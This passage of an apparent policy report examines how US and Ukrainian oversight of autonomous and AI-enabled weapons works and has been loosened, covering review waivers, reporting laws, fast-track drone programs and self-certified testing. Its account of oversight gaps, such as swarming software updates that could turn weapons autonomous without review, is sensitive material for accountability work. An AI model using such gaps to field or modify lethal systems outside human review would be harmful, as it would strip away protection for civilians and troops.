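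For the years up to 2019, the most likely explanation is that few weapons came close to the definition and that managers could treat those few as semi-autonomous. The use of waivers is the explanation with the weakest evidence. The public record does not allow a similar judgment for the years since 2023, because the Pentagon stopped giving clear answers just as the review became easier to use. Officials may have approved several weapons, rejected some or reviewed none.

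### What Congress now has to be told

Congress created three reporting requirements in successive annual defense acts. Section 251 of the fiscal year 2024 act requires the defense secretary to report changes to the directive and explain the reasons for each one. Section 1066 of the fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

The third requirement, in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, is that the secretary notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to what the annual reports must cover, so the committees should learn about the lawyers' work as well as the officials' approvals.

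The deputy secretary still does not have to set an end date for a waiver, but Congress now requires someone to write down an expected duration and a reason that the committees can question. The requirement is part of the US Code and has no expiry date. It also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by replacing Directive 3000.09.

Congress receives the notice after the deputy secretary has granted the waiver. If the deputy secretary waived the review for the search-mode drone on the first day of a war, troops could use it for a month before Congress had to be told. The committees could then hold hearings or restrict funding, but section 1061 gives them no power to cancel the waiver.

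Congress receives no waiver notice for a weapon that a service classifies as semi-autonomous or exempt, or for one that a unit modifies without seeking approval. The annual reports might reveal such cases if the Pentagon considers the weapons lethal autonomous systems, but it would be using the same definition that kept them out of the review.

The public may learn little from these notices and reports, which go to the defense committees. Section 1061 does not require anyone to publish the unclassified part. The Congressional Research Service, which summarized all three laws in March 2026, cited no notice or report submitted under them.

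### The revision ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to revise the directive. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the yearly reviews that follow are meant to account for rapidly evolving AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on the technology could be outdated within six months.

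Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated June 12, Gallego (2026) asked six sets of questions and requested answers within two weeks. He first asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations from causing attacks on US troops. He also asked what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory or in transit through it, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

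Gallego's less familiar argument concerned military bases. The United States needs other countries' permission to use bases on their territory and fly through their airspace. If one of its weapons killed people in a host country, the government there might withdraw that permission. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident, for example by tricking a hastily fielded drone into attacking the wrong vehicle. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and requested any assessment it had made. The argument gives commanders a reason to keep the tests against enemy countermeasures, even if they care only about winning.

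Even in its present form, the senior review would not catch every friendly-fire risk. Both versions of the directive exempt from it a class of air defenses that includes the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Protection with these weapons comes from testing, training and rules for operators, which apply with or without a senior review. A revision that shortened those tests could do more damage than one that made waivers easier.

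Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS the following week. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried. He said that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have strong reasons to reject a drone that might attack them, but weaker reasons to notice errors that harm only people far away.

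The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of Directive 3000.09 by early December, three months after the deadline. In mid-August, the U.S. Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still gave the directive's date as January 25, 2023, with no later change. The list even includes some directives with classified titles, so a formal replacement would probably appear there at some point.

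The revision could make the waiver less important even if the waiver clause stays the same. If the Pentagon widened the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, or again allowed a type of tank to count as a specific target group, the search-mode drone might no longer need senior approval. Congress would receive one notice that the directive had changed, but no waiver notices for the weapons that no longer needed approval. Loosening the waiver clause instead would leave a record for each weapon.

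### The Senate's plan to put the review into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027, on which the Arms Control Association reported in July, would limit the Pentagon's freedom to make such changes by writing the review into law. According to NOTUS, the draft would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The incident reports would cover even weapons that never needed a waiver, because a mistaken attack would count as an incident however the weapon was classified.

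The draft bill would also bar the armed forces from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill takes that phrase from the directive but does not explain what it would mean in practice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz also favored legislation on the human role in using force, though he was relaxed about the Pentagon's revision.

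If Congress put the review into law, the deputy secretary could waive the required approvals only as far as the statute allowed. Congress could also restore the explicit protection for legal reviews that disappeared in 2023. The draft had not reached the Senate floor in June, and Congress was still debating the annual defense bill in early December 2026.

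## Replicator and the US programs that followed it

In August 2023, seven months after the revised Directive 3000.09 took effect, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous air, land and sea systems within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, wanted to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops with drones that commanders could accept losing, which the Pentagon calls "attritable" systems.

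No war set this deadline, and Hicks could not draw on the kind of emergency money that had paid for the MRAP. The fullest account of the program is the June 2026 history by Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, who proposed the program's name. Both took part in the program, and their history is a good source on how officials made decisions but less reliable on whether those decisions were right. It also omits much that is still classified.

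### How the Pentagon saved time

Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, chaired a steering group that met every quarter. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology companies, led a working group that met monthly to clear obstacles. When several offices had to confirm that a drone met a military need, they joined one secure call instead of passing around a memo for weeks, as they normally would have.

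The program also began without a formal requirement, which can take the Joint Staff up to two years to validate. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews, found that DIU instead asked the Joint Staff to match the purchases to requirements it had already approved. One author had worked for DIU's deputy director, and DIU staff helped with the research.

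To fund Replicator, the Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million from other accounts. The first round, Replicator 1, was to cost about $1 billion over two years.

Hicks and her advisers looked for systems that were, in their words, "ready-enough". The first one they announced was the Switchblade 600, a flying munition that AeroVironment had introduced in 2020 and that the Army already used. Two small reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100, were on a list of products cleared for Pentagon use. That clearance mainly concerns cybersecurity and banned foreign parts, so it is weak evidence of how well a drone performs in combat.

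DIU bought new products through a short competition. Companies had about ten days to respond to a problem statement, using five pages of text or fifteen slides, and negotiations with the winners were supposed to take two to three months. Contracts of this type are exempt from many federal purchasing regulations, but Directive 3000.09 and its testing requirement still apply.

Most of these shortcuts did not remove a safety check. Officials validate a requirement to confirm that the military needs a product, and they approve a budget to settle who pays for it. Neither step would show that a drone mistakes tractors for tanks. Officials also made one check stricter by reviewing the cybersecurity of Replicator's suppliers before naming them in public. According to Hicks and Sherman, this was partly why five months passed between the approval of the first systems in December 2023 and their announcement.

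### Testing while the plans were still changing

Replicator affected testing mainly by running usually sequential steps in parallel. Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of DIU, described the method in February 2024 in DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’*. DIU selected drones while Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for the region that includes China, was still working out how to use them. Engineers added the autonomy and control software those plans called for, and testers used exercises that were already scheduled. The command then revised its plans based on the results.

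This saves time, but a legal review and an operational test both depend on how troops will use the weapon. Suppose the military finishes testing a drone that strikes vehicles an operator has chosen, and the command then decides that the drone should search for vehicles by itself. The earlier results would no longer be enough, and someone would have to notice and order new tests.

Hicks denied that Replicator was repeating the old mistake of producing fighter jets before their design was finished. Her defense is strongest for the reconnaissance drones, which companies were already selling, and weaker for the Switchblade. In the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a panel discussion with former officials, Kumar said that the Pentagon increased Switchblade production while it was still receiving reports on the weapon's performance in Ukraine, and planned to adapt later units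 as they came off the line. Another panelist, former Marine Corps commandant David Berger, recommended giving troops a "60% solution," lower than the 80 percent in the motto of the urgent-needs process, and letting them report what works.

The Pentagon also lacked suitable places to test. Haley and colleagues found that most ranges were built for crewed aircraft and ships. Airspace rules limited tests of large swarms and long flights, and testers could not freely jam radio and GPS signals because jamming might disrupt other users. Drone boats mostly ran in controlled waters unlike those where they would fight. These limits put pressure on the schedule and made it harder to verify that products met their contracts.

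The study warns that accelerated purchasing "may also preclude extensive safety testing". This warning is about the method in general, and the study does not identify any Replicator drone that missed a particular test.

Officials openly accepted more risk. Kumar said Replicator had relieved much of her colleagues' "fear of getting in trouble". Admiral Samuel Paparo, soon to lead Indo-Pacific Command, said commanders could take greater risks with drones because no one is on board. He added that offensive weapons demand more human accountability than defensive ones, and that humans must oversee any system that takes lives. This caveat matters because having no crew on board does not protect people near the target.

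### How Replicator dealt with Directive 3000.09

An autonomous drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may fly its whole route alone but carry only a camera. So officials did not treat everything in Replicator as subject to the directive, and Kumar spoke of what DIU would do "if" it applied.

The table shows how the directive's definitions would probably apply to the main purchases the Pentagon has announced. The Pentagon had not disclosed its own classifications by February 2024.

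| Purchase | What it does | Probable position under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost-X and C-100 | Reconnaissance | Outside the directive while unarmed |
| Switchblade 600 | Circles an area, then dives into a target | No senior review if an operator selects each target |
| Altius-600 | Similar, with a longer range | Same, but its software can reportedly do more by itself |
| Uncrewed boats | Intercept other vessels | Depends on their weapons and software |
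| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Prototype for a cheaper long-range strike weapon | No senior review while experimental |
| Swarming software | Coordinates many different drones | Could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one |

The software is the hardest case. DIU bought it separately from the drones so that several companies could improve it and send updates to drones already in the field. For example, twenty munitions might each need an operator to choose a target. If an update lets an operator assign the whole group to an area and the munitions divide up the targets they find there, they have become autonomous weapons, although nobody has bought a new drone. A review tied to the original purchase would not cover this change. The directive covers it only if someone treats the update as a new weapon or a substantial modification.

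Early in the program, DIU began consulting the Pentagon's policy office, which runs the senior review. Kumar said that if the directive applied to software in development, her team would bring in the policy office, "accelerate that review process" and build in the right checks. Unlike some officials, she described the directive's human-judgment standard correctly.

The directive requires a first approval before formal development begins, but Kumar described a plan to contact the policy office while engineers built the software. That may have been proper, since experiments and early prototypes need no approval. However, the longer a program remains a prototype, the more of its design is settled before any senior official examines it.

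The policy office was also involved before the launch. Michael Horowitz, who had managed the 2023 revision of the directive, advised Hicks that summer on whether the technology would be ready in time. Hicks and Sherman call his contribution "especially influential". Few people knew the directive better, so the planners had little excuse for overlooking it. Horowitz had also argued for years that the armed forces should buy large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons.

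Other officials responsible for speeding up the program also had a role in review. Grady, who chaired the steering group with Hicks, was one of the officials whose approval the directive requires before both development and fielding. Hicks could waive those approvals. The group also included senior officials from the defense secretary's office, where the other reviewers work. This arrangement could have improved the reviews by letting reviewers learn about the weapons early and demand changes when they would cost less. It also meant that a reviewer who objected would have delayed a program they were supposed to speed up.

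Hicks and Sherman describe no such objection, and they never mention Directive 3000.09 or legal weapons review. The oversight they describe consisted of weekly updates, monthly meetings and quick decisions on obstacles, all meant to make sure that the drones arrived. A chapter titled "The Problem of Autonomy" is about the military services' reluctance to buy uncrewed aircraft, not machines that choose targets. They grant that some of the Pentagon's many approvals "might be vital", but they complain that any one office could stop a program while none could ensure its success.

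Their silence is only weak evidence that reviews did not take place, because the reviews could be classified or they may have found them too routine to include. The silence does suggest that review was not among the difficulties they remembered best. Nothing like DOT&E's intervention in the MRAP blast tests appears in the public accounts of Replicator.

No waiver for a Replicator weapon is publicly known. The reconnaissance drones did not trigger the senior review, and the Switchblade probably did not either. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials completed a review of the boats and the swarming software, shortened it or never needed one.

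### What the Pentagon delivered

Units received their first Replicator drones in May 2024. T.S. Allen, the former director of Replicator 1 at DIU, said at Brookings in August 2025 that hundreds had arrived by the time he left that summer and that thousands more were on contract. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* cites a similar finding by the Congressional Research Service that hundreds of drones, rather than thousands, had arrived by the August deadline.

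DIU was still reporting that month that the program was on schedule, according to Haley and colleagues. Hicks and Sherman write that they do not know whether industry delivered enough by the deadline and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. The exact target was classified, so outsiders cannot calculate the gap between it and actual deliveries. But the program's former director put the count in the hundreds, which is strong evidence that the program missed its goal of "multiple thousands" unless deliveries rose very sharply in the last few weeks before the deadline.

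The drones that did arrive were useful. Allen described an Army brigade commander in Europe who had taken over a unit that had no modern drones. In exercises, the Switchblades and reconnaissance drones from Replicator became some of the brigade's most lethal equipment. The commander's staff also spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Such feedback is valuable, but troops found these problems after fielding.

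Other parts of the program had more serious trouble. According to Responsible Statecraft, which belongs to a think tank critical of military spending, a Wall Street Journal investigation in September 2025 found that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. Some were unfinished or only concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large groups of different drones.

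The most visible failures involved drone boats. During a Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, a software fault stopped one boat, and another ran into it. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. After the collision, DIU paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, whose autonomy software was involved. L3Harris also had a contract to supply similar software for Replicator.

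Kumar, who had left DIU by then, defended the tests. "They're blowing up some boats," she said, adding that this is what testing and risk-taking look like. She has a point. An accident in testing shows that the software was not ready, but also that someone was checking it, and a collision on a test range is much better than one in the Taiwan Strait.

The accident with the towed boat is harder to excuse, because it endangered a person who had no reason to expect the boat to move. Such failures can also be difficult to explain when the boat and its software are bought from different companies, because each company has an incentive to blame the other, as Haley and colleagues point out. Someone therefore has to make sure before a test that the boat records the commands its software sends and what its engine does.

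### Whether review caused the shortfall

Kumar's remarks at Brookings are at most indirect evidence that review slowed Replicator, because she was talking about future weapons and not explaining why Replicator's drones were late. She was asked whether several ambitious uses of drones would be possible within ten years. She answered that the technology was feasible and that the longest delay would probably come from working through the autonomy directive, testing the systems and deciding where human judgment belongs.

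Participants and critics give other reasons for the shortfall, and the best documented is funding. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Pentagon had planned to spend about $500 million on Replicator in each of those years. By April 2025 it had spent $500 million in total, according to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. On July 4, 2025, eight weeks before the deadline, the president signed a law that provided another $500 million for this kind of drone. Former officials have an interest in blaming Congress, but these dates are public record.

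Production was also slow. Kumar remembered that AeroVironment was making Switchblades "in the single digits" when Replicator began. High winds and wildfires in California later interrupted the company's work. Each Switchblade 600 costs well over $100,000, so the whole $1 billion would have bought fewer than 10,000. Shortages of parts probably mattered less. Kumar thought Replicator's orders were too small to strain suppliers much.

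Software took longer than the planners had expected. Kumar said that after Hicks promised "multiple thousands", everyone concentrated on hardware, but software turned out to be the real challenge. DIU spent about six months gathering test and operational data from separate offices so that developers could use it. Coordinating more than about 30 drones proved much harder than coordinating fewer. These software problems explain why Replicator did not produce working swarms, but not why so few drones arrived, because a unit can receive a Switchblade before the swarming software exists.

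Poor choices account for some of the shortfall in drones. DIU put part of its money into new companies whose products might not be ready within two years, and Kumar acknowledged that some were not. The services also learned of Replicator only shortly before the public did, because Hicks wanted to keep anyone from weakening the plan. Haley and colleagues found that this delayed the training and planning that units need before they can use a new drone.

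Legal review and the senior review do not appear as causes in any of these accounts. A classified review may have delayed some weapon, but the public evidence for late budgets, slow production and immature products is much stronger. The shortage of test ranges also slowed the program. Either removing tests or building more ranges would have saved time, but only more ranges would have shown which products did not work.

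Some of the failures suggest that more checking was needed at the start. If officials selected products that existed only as concepts, a closer review in 2023 could have redirected the money to drones that worked. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, argues that the main question is how to test new technology adequately before buying it in bulk.

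### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

When the two years ended, the Pentagon transferred Replicator 1 from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new part of Special Operations Command. Responsible Statecraft says the Pentagon made the transfer in response to the program's problems, and reports that the group had two years to reach its goals. Hicks and Sherman describe it as a handover that was due when DIU's part ended, though they note that the Wall Street Journal cited delays as one reason. Both explanations may be partly true.

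The counter-drone effort that Hicks's team had started as Replicator 2 moved to a separate joint task force in August 2025. The task force buys base defenses, many of which could fall under the directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons.

The work continued under the new name. In December 2025 Paparo, who by then led Indo-Pacific Command, said that Replicator was still active and that his forces were exercising with it in secure places. So some kind of testing was happening, but outsiders could not see the results. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added a related project, Swarm Forge, to try out new ways of fighting with AI.

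Little is known about how the group reviews its weapons. The transfer did not exempt it from Directive 3000.09. In his June 2026 letter, Senator Gallego raised the group's staffing for preventing civilian harm, among other subjects.

### LUCAS: a cheap drone goes to war

LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a small propeller-driven aircraft that crashes into its target and explodes. Each one costs about $35,000. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, based the design on Iran's Shahed drone, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers. Kumar welcomed LUCAS at Brookings as a move away from drones that cost $150,000 or more.

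The Pentagon first showed the LUCAS drone publicly in July 2025. By December, Central Command had a squadron of them in the Middle East, and US forces used them in combat after the war with Iran began in late February 2026. An April Wall Street Journal article, which Hicks and Sherman cite, called a US drone inspired by Iran the best new American weapon in that war. LUCAS went from its first public showing to combat in about seven months, while Replicator struggled to deliver its drones in two years. LUCAS was simpler, and its designers could copy a weapon already proven in war.

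Central Command's description of LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously does not by itself establish that it is an autonomous weapon. LUCAS would need senior review if it searched an area for radars and attacked what it found, but not if it flew to the coordinates of a radar station.

Even the simple version, which flies to fixed coordinates, needs testing. It will not confuse a tractor with a tank, but jamming can push it off course, and a mobile target may have left by the time it arrives. It is unclear which tests the military completed before sending LUCAS to the Middle East, or how officials classified it under the directive. Its success in the war shows that it could hit targets, but judging whether the checks were sufficient would also require knowing how many drones missed and what they struck instead.

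### One office for almost all drones

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth next put most drone programs under one official. A June 29, 2026, memo created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gives the purpose as faster development, purchasing and "fielding at scale". It does not mention testing or weapons review.

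The office took over small aerial drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and the AI software that guides them. It also absorbed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the manager decides whether programs advance from one stage to the next, can order the services to shift money between programs, and can stop any system from reaching the field.

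A manager with the power to stop a system could be a strong safety check. If the manager doubted the test results for a new targeting program, they could keep it from every unit at once, which no tester at DOT&E can do. But the manager's task is to field drones quickly and in large numbers, while DOT&E has no delivery target.

The memo also leaves out the Pentagon's major acquisition programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The new office is therefore responsible mainly for drones that the operational testing statute does not cover, so their testing depends more on Pentagon policy and the manager's judgment. Outside supervision has also weakened. Scanlon cites a Government Accountability Office finding that DOT&E, after losing most of its civilian staff, monitored only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast purchasing route.

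An autonomous weapon in the manager's portfolio still needs approval through the senior review required by Directive 3000.09, but the manager reports directly to the deputy secretary, the only official who can waive that review. Under Replicator, Hicks held the waiver power and was also personally responsible for a drone program. The 2026 reorganization made that dual role permanent and extended it to nearly every small drone the Pentagon buys.

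Congress may also hear less, because every part of the department must now clear its drone plans with the office before contacting lawmakers. The legal duty to report waivers still applies, but committees often learn of problems through informal conversations with program staff long before a formal notice is due.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Three months later Hegseth announced a new headquarters for autonomous warfare. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has to organize and equip its forces. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command under Owen West, who took leave from running DIU, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

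Hegseth wants the command to practice what he calls "warfighting acquisition". Troops would work directly with engineers and companies, and units near the front would control more of the money and decisions. This could improve testing, because the people testing a drone would be typical users in realistic conditions, as operational testing requires. But it could also remove the separation between buyer and tester. A unit that has chosen a drone, paid for it and needs it next week is poorly placed to report that the drone is unfit for combat.

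Planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command is moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of November 30 that Vincent obtained. The memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The planning team is to consult Congress on purchasing powers by the end of December 2026, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. None of the milestones in Vincent's article concerns testing, legal review or Directive 3000.09. This is not surprising in such a short planning document, and the existing rules apply in the meantime.

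Congress could settle these questions when it considers the new command's powers. If the law lets the command buy weapons as a military service does, it could also require the command to test them and have lawyers review them, as a service must. It could require that the testers not report to the officer in charge of fielding. But the planners may not wait for a law. According to the November memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not act.

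## Ukraine's wartime rules for admitting drones to service

Ukraine has had to rewrite its purchasing rules during an invasion, whereas the Pentagon set Replicator's deadline itself. Since 2022 the Ukrainian government has repeatedly simplified how drones enter service. The main step in this process is codification, in which the Ministry of Defence registers a product as an approved supply item so that the armed forces can buy and use it.

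### The old procedure and the simplification of 2022

The first big change was a simpler approval procedure, which Oleksii Reznikov, then the defense minister, described in Egypt Independent's *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*. Approving one or two drones used to take up to two years. By late 2022, the armed forces had approved seven Ukrainian-made drones in 30 days under the new procedure, and 19 more applications were pending.

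The two figures measure different things, since two years was the longest an approval might take and seven was the number of approvals in a month. Some of those seven applications may have begun much earlier. Reznikov did not say which steps the ministry had dropped, so the time saved could have come from less testing, quicker paperwork or both.

The pace of codification has kept rising. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026), in *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare*, counted 1,526 models of weapons and equipment codified in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day, up from 983 in the same months of 2025. Drones made up more than 300 of the first 1,000 models codified in 2026, according to Censor.NET's *1,000 pieces of military equipment, including more than 300 UAVs* (2026).

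### What a manufacturer has to submit

A company with a new drone sends the ministry five documents. *Codification of military equipment samples*, a guide from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists them and describes the procedure as it stood before a reform in March 2026:

- a description of the product, its purpose and its performance
- a test program, with the method for each test
- a test report, with records that confirm each characteristic the company declares
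- draft technical specifications
- information showing that a set of working design documents exists

The company itself writes the test program, runs the tests and reports the results. It can apply to use a military range through Iron Polygon, a government service for weapons developers, but the guide does not require it to.

A ministry directorate then checks that the documents are complete and correct. The military representative office, which oversees manufacturers for the ministry, reviews the design documents and approves the draft specifications. A temporary commission compares the test results with the declared performance and recommends whether to codify the drone. If the ministry agrees, it assigns the drone a NATO stock code.

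This resembles what the Pentagon calls developmental testing, except that the seller does it. The guide does not ask for operational testing.

The report has to confirm only what the company declares. If a company states that its drone carries two kilograms for 15 kilometers and can lock onto a vehicle from 500 meters, it must supply evidence for all three figures. No step in the guide requires anyone to measure how often the software locks onto a tractor instead of an armored vehicle if the company makes no claim about it.

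### The changes from 2024 to 2026

Codification is the approval of a drone model. Acceptance is a separate step that covers the individual drones the factory delivers. Most of the later changes concern acceptance and purchasing.

In December 2024 the cabinet added a procedure for buying drones to Resolution 1275, its decree on wartime defense purchases. It replaced a pilot project that the government had started in March 2023 and had to renew every year. Unit commanders could buy short-range drones and electronic warfare equipment, such as jammers, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Govt introduces purchases of domestically produced UAVs, EW on permanent basis* (2024). An amendment of December 20 also revised the codification of these products. The ministry explained this revision to companies in *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment*.

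In 2025 the cabinet allowed buyers to accept drones without a state representative present. The supplier issues a quality certificate for each drone, based on its own tests, and is responsible for the certificate's accuracy, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Government eases procurement rules for domestic drones, EW systems*. The date of the change is uncertain because UNN's *The government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment* attributes it to a resolution of February 12, while Mezha's *The government has simplified the procedure for purchasing Ukrainian UAVs* places it at a cabinet meeting on June 11.

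In July 2025 the ministry suspended parts of four orders on drone flights, as it announced in *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. The flight rules no longer apply to single-use drones or to reusable ones under 15 kilograms. Most types no longer have to be entered in the aircraft register, and operators of small drones need only their commander's permission, not a medical examination. The suspended provisions were aviation rules rather than weapons checks, and some were dangerous in wartime, such as one that required operators to put their contact details on the drone, where the enemy could find them.

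According to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*, suppliers of motors and batteries had needed the full set of documents for a codified product. Late in 2025 the government allowed units to buy components directly without those documents.

*Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (World Law Group, 2026) dates the broadest reform to March 2, 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence can now codify a product even if no state buyer has confirmed a need for it. Companies approve their own technical specifications, and the state only registers them. For drones and short-range electronic warfare equipment, the company's quality certificate is enough for a purchase, with no additional state oversight, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

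The ministry presented the certificate as a key change, although buyers could already accept drones on that basis in 2025. The new decision appears to go further, because it exempts the whole purchase from standard state quality assurance, not just the inspection on delivery. Combined with the rule on specifications, it means the same company now writes the specification, tests the drone against it and certifies every drone it delivers. The ministry's technical evaluation before codification is the main remaining state check.

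In April 2026 the cabinet added a route for testing new products in combat, which the law firm Asters describes in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). Under Resolution 489, the ministry may buy a limited quantity of an innovative product, codified or not, and give it to selected units. The test is followed by a report on whether the product performed as declared, whether it solved the intended problem, and whether the ministry should codify it.

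This defers formal approval until after combat use, but it may still be stricter than earlier practice. New products had been reaching combat units in an "unsystematic and uncontrolled" way because no legal procedure existed, according to Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) in *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026). Under Resolution 489, a unit that receives an uncodified drone must at least report on it.

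| Check | What happened to it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of new models | Shortened | 2022 |
| State inspection on delivery | Waived if the company certifies each drone | 2025 |
| Flight, registration and medical rules | Waived for most small and single-use drones | July 2025 |
| Full documents for components | Waived for direct purchases by units | Late 2025 |
| Confirmation that the state needs the product | Waived | March 2026 |
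| State approval of specifications | Waived and passed to the company | March 2026 |
| State quality assurance for drones | Waived and passed to the company | March 2026 |
| Codification of innovative products | Deferred until after combat trials | April 2026 |

### Software and target recognition

None of the published steps mentions AI. The ministry's guide, its announcements of the changes and the lawyers' summaries don't include a test of target recognition, a limit on false alarms or a check of the data used to train the software. Such requirements could still appear in the ministry's separate sample documents for drone makers, in the full text of Resolution 1275, which is more detailed than the summaries, or in a classified order.

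The guide's rules on modified products could cover some software updates. If a company improves the performance of a product already in production, changes its operating conditions or adds a variant, it must conduct "type tests" extensive enough to show the effect of the change. An updated recognition model that locks on from 800 meters instead of 500 would probably require these tests.

A company may correct its specifications without new tests if the correction does not affect performance. If the specifications never mentioned recognition errors, an update could make the drone mistake more tractors for armored vehicles without contradicting them. The guide also required military representatives to approve the test reports and notices of changes. It is unclear how much of that role remains now that companies approve their own specifications.

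The nearest thing to a state test of AI is voluntary. Resolution 310 of March 12, 2026 lets approved companies use the ministry's software platform to train AI models and assess their quality. The platform is free for Ukrainian companies and contains large amounts of labeled photos and video, which companies can use but not copy. As Asters describes it, the project does not require a drone's software to reach a particular score before codification.

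The ministry could fairly easily use the platform to test recognition models independently. It could withhold some of its labeled pictures from every company, run each new model on them and record how often the model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. This would give the ministry its own figure to use in place of the manufacturer's claim. The test would take much less time than a field trial, and the ministry could repeat it after every update. It would not show how the drone behaves under jamming or when its camera is covered in mud.

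Combat trials under Resolution 489 may also produce useful evidence, since the report can include video and log files. But the report is mainly meant to establish whether the product works as declared and helps the unit. A drone could meet both criteria even if it had destroyed some non-military vehicles.

### Legal review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I has bound Ukraine since before its independence. The parliament of Soviet Ukraine ratified the protocol in August 1989, as the Government of Ukraine notes in *Information of Ukraine pursuant to paragraph 12 of the General Assembly resolution*. Martial law does not suspend Ukraine's duty under Article 36 to review new weapons.

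In 2024 Ukraine had no formal system for such reviews. The Defence Ministry's legal department conducted them ad hoc, according to the ministry's voluntary report on the law of war. The report dates from late 2024, according to *Ukraine’s New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (Articles of War, 2025), written by two officers in that department.

The voluntary report gives one example, a review of three explosive devices for use against infantry (the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200). The lawyers had to decide whether these were antipersonnel mines, which Ukraine has agreed not to use. They concluded that the devices were lawful as long as a soldier sets them off by remote control and nobody can fit them with a detonator that the victim triggers.

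That conclusion depends on a design feature. A lawyer's approval of a drone might likewise depend on the operator selecting each target. A software update could change that, as with Replicator's swarming software. The codification guide has no step in which the company reports such an update to the lawyers.

The ministry planned a more systematic review, in which a commission with a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist would assess weapons as part of the purchasing process. The commission would first check for specific bans, such as those on blinding lasers, and then apply the general principles of the law of war. It could reject a weapon or restrict how troops use it. The general principles would matter most for an AI-enabled drone, but the plan does not mention a software expert who could assess recognition errors.

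The ministry expected to adopt this system as a legal act before the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether it did. Ukraine's 2026 submission to the United Nations lists many laws and orders that implement the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, but none on weapons review. The ministry's descriptions of codification don't mention a legal opinion either. These omissions suggest that the system was not adopted, but they are not conclusive, because the list may be incomplete and the legal department could still be reviewing weapons outside the codification process.

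Geneva Call, a humanitarian organization, recommends in its booklet for Ukrainian forces, *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), that every autonomous system undergo technical certification, an Article 36 review and a check of its emergency shutdown before combat use. The booklet does not describe any of these as an existing requirement. It also warns that Ukraine's armed forces lack clear regulations on using uncrewed systems, which could lead to violations.

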